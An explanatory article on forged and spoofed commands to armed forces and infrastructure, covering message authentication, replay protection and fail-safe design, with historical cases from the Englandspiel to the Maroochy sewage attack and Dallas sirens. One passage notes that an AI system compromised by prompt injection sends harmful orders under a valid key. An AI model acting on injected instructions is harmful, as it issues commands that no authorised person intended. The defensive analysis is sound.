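# Forged Commands to Military Forces and Critical Infrastructure, and the Authentication of Orders Given by or through AI

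## Command channels and how a receiver checks an order

A forged command is an order that appears to come from someone entitled to give it but does not. Armed forces, railways, water companies, power utilities and satellite operators direct people and machines from a distance by radio, telephone line or computer network. Anyone who can send a convincing message over such a link can direct those people and machines too. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its *Unauthorized Message* (2026) uses the example of Dallas, where intruders set off tornado sirens across the city when no tornado was approaching.

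The usual defence against forged orders is for the receiver to check who sent an order before carrying it out, and to refuse it if the check fails. Much equipment makes no such check. The problem has become harder now that AI systems operate machines and relay people's orders to them, because an order can arrive over the proper link from the proper system without any person having intended it.

A command channel is the path an order takes to the person or machine that carries it out. Besides the wire or radio link, it includes the operator's account, the control-room software, the network, the transmitter and the small computer that moves the equipment. An attacker can enter at any of these points.

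### Five ways an order goes wrong

For example, a water company has a valve, V-12, that lets water out of a storage tank. A small computer beside the valve, called the controller, turns it when an order arrives from a control room across town. This afternoon's order is to open V-12 to 20%.

That order is forged if an outsider invents and transmits it, and altered if someone along the route intercepts the real one and changes 20% to 84%. It is replayed if someone records it today and sends it again next week, when the tank is low and the valve should stay shut, and delayed if someone holds it back and releases it an hour late. A thief with an operator's password may also log in to the control-room system and send a genuine order from a stolen account. Finally, the operator may send a genuine order by mistake, because she meant V-21 or misread the level.

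Spoofing is sending a message that the receiver believes came from someone else, and a forged order is a clear example. The *spoofing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a broader definition, "deliberate inducement of a user or resource to take incorrect action", which would also cover most fraud.

Unlike forgery, jamming stops orders from arriving, either by overwhelming the link with noise or by cutting it, so checking the sender doesn't help. MITRE's *Block Command Message* recommends keeping a second route for critical orders, such as a radio or mobile call to a technician who can operate the equipment by hand.

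False sensor data is also different from a false order, but easier to confuse with one. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* entry distinguishes false command messages from false reporting messages, and the NIST glossary describes how a transmitter can feed a satellite-navigation receiver wrong signals so that it computes the wrong position or time. A drone with a false position may fly to the wrong place while obeying valid orders. At the water company, a false reading of the tank level may lead an honest operator to open a valve that should stay shut. The controller then receives a genuine but mistaken order, and inspecting the order will not reveal the false reading behind it.

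### Authentication, authorisation and freshness

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines authentication as verifying a claim that a person or system has some attribute, usually an identity. Someone first presents the claimed identity, then presents evidence for it. Shirey prefers a separate term for checking that nobody has changed the data. Engineers mostly use "authentication" to mean checking both who sent a message and that it was not altered, which is the useful sense for orders.

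Authorisation means checking that this sender is allowed to give this order now. A laboratory technician at the water company may prove her identity and still have no right to open V-12. The shift supervisor may have that right on most days, but not while a diver is inspecting the tank.

An attacker can record a genuine order and send it again later without breaking any code or stealing any key. To detect such a replay, the receiver needs evidence that the order is fresh. GCVE's *Authentication Bypass by Capture-replay*, an entry in a public register of software flaws, lists 455 replay vulnerabilities. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, names time stamps and nonces as the two main remedies. With a time stamp, the order carries its time of sending or an expiry time. A nonce is a random number too long to guess. The controller sends one to the control room and accepts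 only an order that comes back with the same number. A counter works too, if every order carries a higher number than the one before. The choice depends mostly on the hardware. Time stamps need clocks that agree, and a counter needs memory that survives a power cut. A nonce needs a return path, so it can't be used with a siren that can only receive.

Encryption alone hides an order's content from anyone without the key, but it doesn't show the receiver who sent the order or whether it was altered. *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (Savchenko, 2026), a design for emergency messages from spacecraft, warns that encryption without authentication lets an attacker flip bits in a message blindly. Many ciphers combine the message with a stream of key bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. For example, an order to open a valve to 20%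 might encode the number 20 in binary as 00010100. An attacker without the key could flip the second bit of the encrypted number. The receiver would then decrypt it as 01010100, or 84, and open the valve to 84%.

TETRA is a European standard for two-way radio. *All cops are broadcasting*, by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, says that police forces, emergency services and militaries use it around the world, as do pipeline operators and electric and water utilities that control equipment remotely. In 2025 the researchers' firm, Midnight Blue, disclosed a second batch of flaws. According to The Stack, a technology news site, encrypted TETRA text messages have no replay protection, so an attacker can record one and send it again to a person or a machine. The site also lists a lack of message authentication in the protocol, which lets an outsider insert voice or data. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue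 discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that the firm confirmed every flaw by experiment and, in one demonstration, put false industrial-control traffic onto the radio link.

The reverse arrangement, authentication without encryption, makes sense for a valve. Anyone may read the order to open V-12 to 20%, as long as only an authorized sender can issue it. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buyer's guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eleven partner bodies, suggests a signed but unencrypted mode as an interim measure for operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

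### Tags, signatures and the keys behind them

To make the order checkable, the control room adds some fields. The full message now contains:

- recipient: V-12
- action: open to 20%
- counter: 1042
- expiry time: 14:05:30
- tag

The tag can be a message authentication code (MAC), a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key that sender and receiver share. The most familiar kind is HMAC, which Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST standard, specify as

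T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

H is a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a string of fixed length (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256) so that even the smallest change to the message gives an unrecognisably different result. M is the message, K₀ is the key after padding to a standard length, and ipad and opad are two fixed patterns. The sign ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The sender mixes the key with one pattern and hashes the result together with the order, then mixes the key with the other pattern and hashes that together with the first hash. The second pass is needed because, with many hash functions, someone who sees a message and a single hash of key plus message can lengthen the message and work out the matching hash without the key.

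The control room computes the tag T from the recipient, action, counter and expiry time, and sends T with those fields. The controller uses the same key to recompute the tag from the fields it receives, then compares the result with the tag in the message. If someone changed 20 to 84 on the way, the two tags differ. The tag has to cover every field, because an attacker can change any uncovered field without being detected. Designers often get details like this wrong. Abadi and Needham's *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* gives informal rules that, by their account, would have prevented a considerable number of published errors.

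A digital signature does the same job with a pair of keys. The control room computes the tag with a private key, which it keeps secret. Each controller uses the matching public key to check whether the tag was made with that private key for that message. The public key cannot be used to make tags, so it need not be secret.

Suppose a company has 300 valves that share one MAC key. A burglar who breaks into one roadside cabinet and reads the key from its controller can command all 300. Giving each valve its own key limits the loss to one valve, but the company must then create, install and replace 300 secret keys. Savchenko assumes this arrangement for spacecraft, with a separate 256-bit key for each. If the company uses signatures instead, the controller holds only a public key, which the burglar cannot use to forge commands.

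The sender and the receiver can both produce valid MAC tags, so the controller can use a tag to authenticate an order, but, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out, the tag gives no assurance to a third party. After an accident, an investigator could not tell from the tag alone whether the control room or someone with access to the controller had made it. A signature can settle that question, and it also lets a receiver check an order that came through intermediaries.

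To rely on a signature, the controller needs assurance that the public key belongs to the control room. This usually comes from a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted issuer, and the controller also needs a way to check whether the issuer has withdrawn it. Savchenko rejects this system for emergency messages because it uses computing power and because the issuer may be unreachable during a jamming attack. The argument is sound for a few parties who know each other in advance and exchange messages in one fixed format, but it is weaker for a utility whose contractors and equipment change every year.

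The extra length matters little for either method on most links. In Savchenko's design, the identifier, counter, time stamp and 128-bit tag lengthen a message from 250 bits to 448, which adds about 21 milliseconds to the sending time at 9,600 bits per second.

### Guessing a tag

An attacker without the key can still guess the tag. A tag of t bits has 2^t possible values, so a random guess has a 1 in 2^t chance of being right, which is about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits and 1 in 18 billion billion for 64. After N attempts, the chance that one has succeeded is roughly N/2^t, so a receiver that allowed unlimited attempts would eventually accept a forgery.

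Sönmez Turan and Brandão require a cap on failed checks wherever designers have shortened the tag, and the key must be retired when the cap is reached. In their example, the tag has 64 bits and the system tolerates a forgery risk of 1 in 2^40, about one in a trillion. That permits 2^24 failures, or 16.8 million, which an attacker trying once a second would need 194 days to use up. With a 32-bit tag, the shortest that the draft allows, even a tolerated risk of about one in a million permits only 4,096 failures, a little over an hour of trying. The cap also lets an attacker who cannot forge an order block genuine ones. The attacker can send invalid messages until the controller retires its key, and the control room then cannot command the valve until someone installs a new one.

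These odds assume that the receiver reveals only whether it accepted an order. *SatBleed* (2026), a security analysis of satellite radio modules, found that in two of the three modules, the time taken to compare secret values depended on the data. If a comparison stops at the first wrong byte, a guess with more correct bytes at the start takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who measures the timing precisely can work out the tag byte by byte.

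### The receiver's checks in order

When the order for V-12 arrives, the controller goes through the following steps and refuses the order at the first failure.

1. The message has the right length and names V-12 as recipient.
2. The expiry time, 14:05:30, has not passed on the controller's own clock.
3. The counter, 1042, is higher than that of the last order the controller accepted.
4. The tag matches the one that the controller computes itself. Only now does the controller store 1042 as the latest counter.
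5. The sender has permission to open this valve at this time.
6. The action lies within fixed limits for the valve, for instance never more than 40% open.

Savchenko's receiver follows much the same sequence up to the tag. It checks the time, length, counter and tag in that order, then updates the stored counter and time. The simple comparisons come first so that the receiver spends little effort on junk. They prove nothing until the tag has passed, because a forger can write any time and any counter into a message. The receiver must therefore update the stored values only after the tag has passed. If it stored the counter before checking the tag, one forged message with an enormous counter would make every later genuine order look old.

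As a compromise, Savchenko sets the time window at two seconds. This allows for a second of delay on the link and a clock error of three parts per million, which adds up to about 130 milliseconds in half a day. If the clock is wrong by more than the window allows, the receiver refuses genuine messages. An attacker can cause this by sending false satellite-navigation time, and Savchenko's fallback is to rely on the counter alone until the clocks agree again. Receivers that do not share their records of past counters could each accept the same recorded message once. Including the recipient's name in the order prevents this for the valves, because V-13 refuses an order for V-12.

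| Failure | Check that catches it | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Tag | A lucky guess, or a forger who has the key |
| Altered order | Tag | A lucky guess, or an attacker who has the key |
| Replayed or delayed order | Counter for a replay, expiry time for a delay | An order held back briefly that arrives before it expires and before any newer order |
| Genuine order from a stolen account | None of the message checks; permissions stop what the account holder may not do | Every order that the account holder may give |
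| Genuine order that is mistaken | None of the message checks; fixed limits stop extreme values | Every wrong order within the limits |

The bottom two rows are the difficult cases. A thief in an operator's account sends orders with a correct tag, a new counter and a valid expiry time, because the control-room software adds all three whoever is at the keyboard. The thief therefore has to be stopped at login. CISA observes that a single shared administrator account is not unusual on OT devices, which makes the password easier to steal and leaves no record of who changed what. It cites a better practice on American freight railways, where changing safety-critical signalling logic commonly requires a password, a one-time code and a press of a physical button on the trackside unit. Few password thieves will travel to the track to press it. But a water company's engineers don't travel to their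 remote equipment on most days either, and CISA concedes that such controls would be hard to apply to every component.

A controller can catch a mistaken order only by checking it against the information it has about the valve. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product ignores commands that create known safety concerns, or maintenance commands that arrive during normal operation. A limit of 40% would block an order for 84%, regardless of who sent it or whether its tag was valid, but it would not block an order for 20% sent to the wrong valve. Orders from an AI system compromised by prompt injection belong in the same category, because they are sent under a valid key. Prompt injection is text planted in what a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

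### Refusing an order, and what the machine does next

A receiver is fail-closed if it refuses any order it cannot verify, including when the check itself breaks down. Under a US government security control reproduced by myctrl.tools, a component should fail in a state that denies access. *SatBleed* documents a radio module, SatNOGS-COMMS, that did not do this. Its software ignored the error values that its cryptographic functions returned, so it treated a check that had crashed as passed. Such failures can occur in orbit because high-energy particles can knock a program into an invalid state.

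After a receiver refuses an order, the valve, train or aircraft it controls still has to do something. The safe state is the condition that a machine keeps or enters when it has no valid order. Choosing that state can mean deciding whether security or preventing damage matters more. NIST defines *fail secure* as failing in a way that keeps the system secure but may still cause damage, and *fail safe* as failing in a way that prevents damage to property and life but may give up some security. For example, a vault door should stay locked when its electronics fail, but a fire exit should open.

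A train's safe state is usually to stop, but not in a burning tunnel. V-12's safe state depends on what the valve feeds. It should shut if it feeds fuel to a burner, and probably open if it feeds cooling water. (Plant engineers call a valve "fail-closed" if a spring shuts it when the power goes. This is separate from whether its controller refuses orders, so a fail-closed controller can have a valve that springs open.) An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it has to keep flying on its last valid instructions, circle, turn back or land. Each of these uses fuel and depends on a reliable position. The nearest NIST term is *fail soft*, which means shutting down the non-essential functions and keeping the rest.

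An attacker can also try to trigger the safe state. A jammer who cannot forge orders can still stop a train that brakes whenever valid orders cease, and an expired certificate can stop it without an attacker. CISA says that operators fear this kind of downtime enough to leave authentication switched off, so it asks for certificates that "fail loudly" while critical processes continue. This is a deliberate departure from fail-closed design, and how much it weakens security depends on which orders the equipment still accepts. A controller that ignores a certificate's expiry date can still check the signature on every order, but one that falls back to accepting unsigned orders is open to anyone who can make a certificate fail.

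## Forged orders to soldiers and secret agents

Forgers have deceived soldiers and secret agents with false orders, even though people can notice things that a valve controller cannot, such as an unfamiliar voice or a request that makes no sense. Three well-documented radio cases come from the occupied Netherlands, the air war over Germany and the Colombian jungle.

### The Englandspiel, 1942–44

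The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was the British wartime organisation that sent agents into occupied Europe to arm resistance groups. Its operators in the Netherlands reported to London in coded Morse. Because the enemy might capture both a radio and its code, each operator had a security check, a deliberate mistake agreed in advance. Huub Lauwers, for example, had to garble letters at positions that were multiples of sixteen. If he left these mistakes out, London was to understand that he was transmitting under German control.

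The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942. Hermann Giskes, an officer of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, wanted to use the radio link rather than shut it down. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, Lauwers first sent three telegrams he was carrying, which he had coded before his arrest with the check in place. The check was part of the text of these genuine messages, so it could not reveal that the Germans now decided when they were sent.

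On 19 March Lauwers sent the first message under German direction and omitted the check. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, was then receiving SOE's radio traffic. Its staff noticed the omission and told SOE. All 17 messages Lauwers had sent as a free man had included the check, but Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed an agent's arrival but let a supply drop go ahead. The agent, Nol Baatsen, parachuted in before the end of the month. An informer who knew SOE's password was waiting for him, and Dutch police working for the Germans arrested him.

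SOE then helped the Germans improve their forgeries. When another captured operator, Han Jordaan, left out his security check, London reminded him to use it, and he had little choice but to give it to Giskes. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) quotes one such reply from the released files: "You ought to use your security checks." SOE's French section made the same mistake when it asked a captured operator why he had forgotten his check and told him to include it in future, according to the CIA's *Review SOE in France*.

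By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London. They asked for men and weapons, which the British flew in. Giskes also arranged seemingly independent evidence that London could compare with the radio reports. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of his memoir, says that he planted newspaper stories about invented sabotage, blew up a barge full of junk in Rotterdam and let some downed British airmen escape through Spain.

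In January 1953 the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that figures of 54 agents captured and 47 executed were "substantially correct" (Hansard, 1953). Lashmar and Staerck report that 56 agents were sent and eight survived, which implies 48 deaths. Their lower figure of 36 executions covers only the killings at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

### Why London ignored the missing checks

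MI6 had faced the same problem a few weeks earlier. The Germans made one of its operators, Willem van der Reyden, transmit for them. When he too left out his check, MI6 broke off contact, in effect acting as a fail-closed receiver. Joseph Schreieder, the German police officer who worked with Giskes, also wrote that London never answered, according to CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964). The risk of failing closed is that a free operator who forgets the check loses contact with the only people who can help him.

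SOE had some reason to distrust its own checks. According to TracesOfWar, weak transmitters garbled many messages, and a check consisting of one wrong letter was easy to miss among the other errors. Clerks sometimes skipped the groups of letters that contained it. Each operator also had a recognisable rhythm on the Morse key, but SOE began recording these rhythms only in 1943, and a skilled operator could imitate one. The staff therefore judged messages mainly by their content, which Giskes wrote carefully.

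A series of missing checks was much stronger evidence of capture than a single one. Suppose that a free operator's check was missing from one message in five, that a captured operator always left it out, and that London initially put the chance of capture at 1 in 20. One missing check would raise that chance to about 21 percent, three in a row to 87 percent, and four to 97 percent. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a faulty transmitter could cause a whole run of them. SOE looked into each missing check separately and never kept a tally over time.

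Lauwers tried other warnings. He had told the Germans that his check was to misspell "stop", and he sent many messages with this false check until November 1942. By his own account, he also inserted pieces of the word "caught" into his transmissions.

Leo Marks, who oversaw SOE's codes, became suspicious because the Dutch traffic contained so few mistakes. Agents who coded messages in hiding made errors, and London regularly received texts that nobody could decipher. *Chef de Codage*, a London Review of Books review of Marks's memoir, says that the Dutch traffic ran for six months without one. By his own later account, Marks sent the Dutch station a deliberately garbled message that a professional codebreaker could read but an ordinary agent could not, and the station replied. SOE's rules kept him from officially criticising the Dutch section, and his superiors did nothing for months.

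The most direct warning came from two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Johan Ubbink, who escaped in August 1943 and reported what had happened through the Dutch legation in Switzerland. Giskes sent London a message in another agent's name saying the two had changed sides. When they reached Britain, the authorities locked them up from 27 May to 20 June 1944. According to Hansard, a minister later told Parliament that this was only a precaution to make sure their escape story was genuine.

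Some in the Netherlands suspected that a traitor had betrayed the agents or that London had sacrificed them for a larger deception. In 1949 the Foreign Office admitted mistakes but said that its inquiries had found no grounds for suspecting treachery, and Hansard records that a Dutch parliamentary commission endorsed this. The historian M. R. D. Foot, who had full access to the surviving files, also rejected the theory of a sacrifice. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd 2002) lists Foot's explanations: poor training, pressure for results, senior officers focused on other countries, and an unwillingness to believe the worst. Van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call this "tunnel vision", and notes that other SOE sections ignored similar signs. That makes incompetence the likelier explanation, since a Dutch traitor would not explain the same blunder in the French section. But suspicion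 has persisted, partly because officials destroyed some of the papers.

SOE eventually had its agents drop "blind", with nobody told to meet them, a remedy that did not depend on better codes. According to a secret British history reproduced by Englandspiel.eu, agents had to arrive this way when flights resumed in March 1944. A captured radio operator could then no longer arrange for Germans to meet them.

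### Operation Corona, 1943

German night-fighter pilots depended on ground controllers, who used radar and observer reports to tell them by radio where the British bombers were heading. From October 1943, German speakers in the Royal Air Force, many of them Jewish refugees, impersonated these controllers by transmitting on their frequencies from Kent. They cancelled earlier orders, sent fighters to the wrong city or told them to land at once.

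The first attempt came during a raid on Kassel on the night of 22 October. The German controller soon realised what was happening and warned his pilots not to listen to the enemy. When he swore in anger, the British speaker announced that the Englishman was now swearing, and the controller had to insist that he was the one swearing.

The Luftwaffe next put women on the air, but the British had German-speaking women ready to replace the men. It also broadcast music from an ordinary radio station, using different kinds of tune to stand for different cities, and the British jammed the station. Neither countermeasure gave pilots a reliable way to tell a real controller from a false one, because each relied on a secret that the British could discover.

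A pilot might have recognised his usual controller's voice, though radio noise made that difficult. He could also have asked the speaker to prove who he was, but the Luftwaffe had given him no quick way to check, and a bomber flew three or four miles in every minute he hesitated. Some pilots were confused, but it is hard to establish how many followed a false order. The RAF still lost 43 of the 569 bombers it sent to Kassel, so the false orders did not keep the fighters away. They could still help the bombers even if no pilot obeyed them, because a pilot who distrusted both voices might ignore the real controller too, which had the same effect as jamming.

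### Challenge and reply

Armed forces check doubtful radio orders by challenge and reply, in which the receiver asks a question that only the genuine sender can answer. In an invented example, a patrol with the call sign Heron is guarding a bridge when a voice claiming to be its headquarters, Anchor, orders it to withdraw. Heron and Anchor carry identical cards, valid for one day, with 26 rows, ten columns and two random letters in each box. Heron's radio operator picks a box and says, "Authenticate Kilo Four." The caller must reply with the two letters in row K, column 4. If they match Heron's card, the patrol obeys. If they don't match, or no answer comes, it stays at the bridge and reports the call by another route.

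An impostor who guesses has one chance in 676 (26 × 26) of being right. An enemy who overhears the exchange learns the answer for only one box, which both sides then cross out, so a recording is useless later. Heron has to choose the box because an impostor would pick one whose answer he had already overheard.

The procedure confirms that somebody with the card is at the other end, but it does not protect the words of the order. An impostor can call the real Anchor while pretending to be Heron, pass on the challenge and read the genuine reply back to the patrol. A MAC would prevent this substitution because it covers the text of the order. With paper cards, the two sides can get partial protection by using a different card for each kind of order, so that a reply obtained for a routine call will not authenticate a withdrawal.

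Challenge and reply also takes time, and it works badly when one controller is talking to a hundred pilots. The controller can instead read out a code that is valid for the current five minutes, and each pilot checks it against his card. This is faster, but an enemy who hears the code can repeat it until the five minutes are up. Nuclear forces likewise check the code in an order against codes they received in advance.

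An enemy who captures the card can give the correct reply to every challenge. An operator therefore also needs a secret signal that means "I am a prisoner", and the people receiving the messages need to act on it, which SOE failed to do.

### Operation Jaque, 2008

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, held hostages for years in jungle camps, among them former presidential candidate Íngrid Betancourt and three American contractors. The commander in charge of the hostages, Gerardo Aguilar Ramírez, known as César, received orders from his superiors by radio. Colombian army intelligence listened to their radio traffic long enough to learn the codes and the operators' habits. Its own operators then impersonated each side to the other, so César's side and his superiors both believed they were still in contact.

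The false orders told César to gather the hostages, who were in separate groups, and put them on a humanitarian organisation's helicopter that would take them to FARC's new leader. FARC had released hostages to real humanitarian missions by helicopter earlier that year, so the plan sounded familiar. On 2 July 2008 soldiers posing as aid workers landed, loaded 15 hostages and invited César and another guerrilla aboard. The soldiers overpowered the two men once the helicopter was in the air. Nobody fired a shot during the operation, although about 60 guerrillas were in the area.

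A code word sent by radio would not have helped César if the army already knew the codes, and the army could have relayed any question it couldn't answer. He needed out-of-band confirmation, meaning approval over a second channel that the forger can't read or write to. A courier who knew the leadership personally could have provided it, but would have had to travel a long way through territory full of troops. César instead relied on voices and procedures he had trusted for months. The visitors' appearance also helped deceive him. President Álvaro Uribe later admitted that one soldier had worn the Red Cross emblem, which the laws of war protect from such use.

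A Swiss radio station reported two days after the rescue that the United States had paid $20 million for it. If that were true, César might have been bribed rather than deceived. Colombia denied the report and later decided to extradite César to the United States on kidnapping and drug charges, which makes it less likely that he was bribed.

### False evacuation and surrender orders

Forgers can now send an order directly to thousands of people's phones. On 21 September 2017, fake text messages and Facebook posts told American military families and non-essential civilian staff in South Korea to evacuate. ClearanceJobs (2017), a site for people with US security clearances, reports that recipients were not fooled, although they regularly trained for such an order. The evacuation procedure included a second check that an order was authentic. The military heard of the hoax within an hour of the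 first messages, according to Stars and Stripes (2017), and publicly denied sending them.

North Korea might also have reacted to the false evacuation orders. It had tested its largest nuclear bomb less than three weeks earlier, according to Yang (2017), *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders sent to U.S. military, families*. Nautilus Institute's *US Forces Korea* (2018) points out that the start of an evacuation could suggest that the United States was about to attack. North Korea had no part in the American procedure for checking orders, so a false order could still have alarmed it even if every family ignored it.

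On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms. A deepfake is a recording that software has generated or altered to show something that never happened. The television channel Ukraine 24 said that hackers had put the surrender message on its ticker and on a news website, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Zelensky quickly answered with his own video, saying that Ukrainians would not lay down any weapons, as International Business Times' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia* (2022) reports. No Ukrainian unit is known to have obeyed the fake order.

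The video was crude, and Zelensky's head sat awkwardly on a motionless body. The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* recounts that the government had also warned two weeks earlier that Russia might fake a surrender. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that people should not assume such fakes would always be so badly made. A better fake would be harder to spot, but a soldier could still ask why an order to surrender had come from a news ticker instead of his commander.

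### Cloned voices and a hijacked prayer app

Operation Corona needed native speakers who could imitate an officer, but software can now copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, often sent to other current or former officials. That summer the State Department told its diplomats that someone had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

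In February 2025, callers in Italy posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked wealthy businessmen for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. He could have checked by ringing the ministry on a number he found himself, but the callers had given him a reason to act quickly and secretly.

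These calls went to officials and businessmen, not to troops over military radio. They matter to armed forces because a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, either for a soldier or for a drone swarm that takes spoken commands.

The reported hijack of an Iranian prayer app in 2026 reached soldiers as well as much of the public. At 9:52 a.m. Tehran time on 28 February, the day the American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, users of BadeSaba Calendar started receiving notifications that help had arrived. *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Wired's report that the messages came over 30 minutes and that nobody had claimed responsibility. Schneier infers from the speed that a government was probably behind them. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) also calls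 the app "reportedly hijacked" and says the messages urged members of the army to surrender.

Accounts differ on the timing. Fortune (2026), citing the security firm Flashpoint, reports that surrender instructions for the Revolutionary Guard followed on the Sunday, while the security researcher Olejnik says calls to lay down arms came within the first half hour. The app's reach is also uncertain. Fortune reports more than 5 million downloads, and Olejnik reports 37 million installations.

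The notifications arrived through the app's own system, so phones accepted them. That system could confirm only that a message came from the prayer app, which had no authority to give soldiers orders. Because the messages offered amnesty, they did not need to pass as orders from an Iranian commander. They resembled leaflets dropped from an aircraft, but came through an app that people already trusted. It is unclear whether any soldier acted on them, because anyone who deserted during the bombing would have had other reasons to leave.

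## Sewage pumps in Maroochy and warning sirens in Dallas

A pump or a siren, unlike a soldier, carries out any correctly formatted message unless an engineer has built in a check. In 2000 a man with stolen radio equipment used this weakness to spill sewage in the Australian district of Maroochy Shire. In 2017 someone used it to set off every outdoor warning siren in Dallas. A false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 looked similar to the public, but an authorised employee had sent it by mistake, so checking the sender would not have stopped it.

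### The Maroochy pumping stations

Maroochy Shire, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, had around 120,000 residents. Its sewage ran downhill through 880 kilometres of pipe, and 142 stations pumped it onward. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had installed a small computer at each station. The computer started and stopped the pumps on instructions from a control centre and sent back alarms and other data. The computers and the control centre communicated by two-way radio, through repeaters that relayed the signals.

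Each station's messages carried its identification number, but the system did not check that they came from that station. According to Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, the system had no cyber security defences. Anyone with a suitable radio, one of the station computers and the contractor's configuration software could choose a station's number and send messages under it.

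Vitek Boden had all three. He had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years before he resigned in December 1999. He then asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January 2000. In February the sewerage system began to malfunction. Pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the control centre, and the central computer lost contact with some of the stations.

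### From suspected faults to an arrest

Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. This was a sensible guess, because the equipment was new and a badly configured station can produce the same symptoms as a hostile command. Staff reinstalled all the software, but the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself. Stringfellow concluded that an outsider was sending commands by radio.

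Hunter Watertech assigned an employee named Yager to the problem, and he recorded all the traffic on the radio network. The harmful messages seemed to come from station 14. He went there and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering, so he changed its number to 3. From then on, any message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he exchanged messages with the false station and blocked it for a while. The intruder then briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and returned as station 1.

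Renumbering helped Yager because the intruder did not yet know about it, and it stopped helping as soon as the intruder chose another number. A message authentication code would have given every station a lasting secret instead. But it might not have stopped Boden, because his station computer was genuine Hunter Watertech equipment and would have held a valid key until someone noticed the theft and the council cancelled the key.

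On the evening of 23 April, someone using station 4's number disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. Police stopped Boden's car at about 10 p.m. and found a station computer set to identify itself as station 4, a two-way radio, and a laptop on which the configuration software had last run at 9:31 p.m. Abrams and Weiss describe a chance traffic stop in one passage and surveillance in another, while Computerwoche reports that private investigators working for the water service told police where he was. The surveillance account is more likely, since Boden was already a suspect by then.

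At his trial Boden argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages sent on one day under three numbers, only one of which the prosecution attributed to him. Two engineers testified that people trying to repair the system had sent the messages under the other two. The dispute was hard to settle from the equipment, which, as Abrams and Weiss point out, kept too few records for an investigation. But the prosecution showed that the laptop's start-up and shut-down times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log.

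The case summary in Queensland Judgments lists 30 convictions: 27 for computer offences, two for stealing and one for serious environmental harm. The sentence was two years in prison. On 10 May 2002 the Queensland Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged, and the High Court of Australia refused a further appeal in 2003.

Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 occasions when Boden drove around the area issuing commands. They put the spill at 800,000 litres, roughly what the shire's sewers carried in half an hour. It ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a Hyatt Regency hotel. An environmental official said that marine life died, the creek turned black and residents found the stench unbearable. The *Case Profile* from Tofino Security, which sells industrial security products, puts the spill at up to a million litres and adds that the sewage polluted more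 than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area. Some news reports say millions of litres. The court also ordered Boden to pay the council A$13,110.77, according to HITBSecNews (2001).

### The Dallas sirens

Dallas uses 156 outdoor sirens to tell people to take shelter from severe weather. All of them went off at 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, and the city did not silence the whole system until 1:17 a.m., according to the City of Dallas' *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017). In those 95 minutes the sirens went through about 15 cycles of 90 seconds each, SEN News reports.

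Residents called 911 to ask what was happening. Associated Press' *Not so silent night* (2017) reports about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m. The city normally received about half that number from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., so calls were arriving at more than four times the usual average rate. About 800 came in the first 15 minutes after midnight. The longest wait was six minutes, and anyone reporting a heart attack or a fire had to wait in the same queue.

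Engineers finally stopped the noise by shutting down the sirens' radio system and repeaters by hand, which left Dallas without sirens in case of a real tornado. Rocky Vaz, the city's emergency management director, expected the system to be running again by late Sunday, according to The Express Tribune. He said the city would rely on local media, 911 calls and a federal radio alert system until then.

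The attacker used radio and did not break into a computer network. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Lack of Encryption Causes Dallas Emergency Siren Hack* (2017), the city admitted that its staff had not set the system to send an encrypted signal. Encryption was therefore available, and turning it on was the obvious fix. But unless the system also checked that each signal was new, someone could still record an encrypted signal during a routine test and replay it later. The radio emergency stop on Polish trains has a similar weakness.

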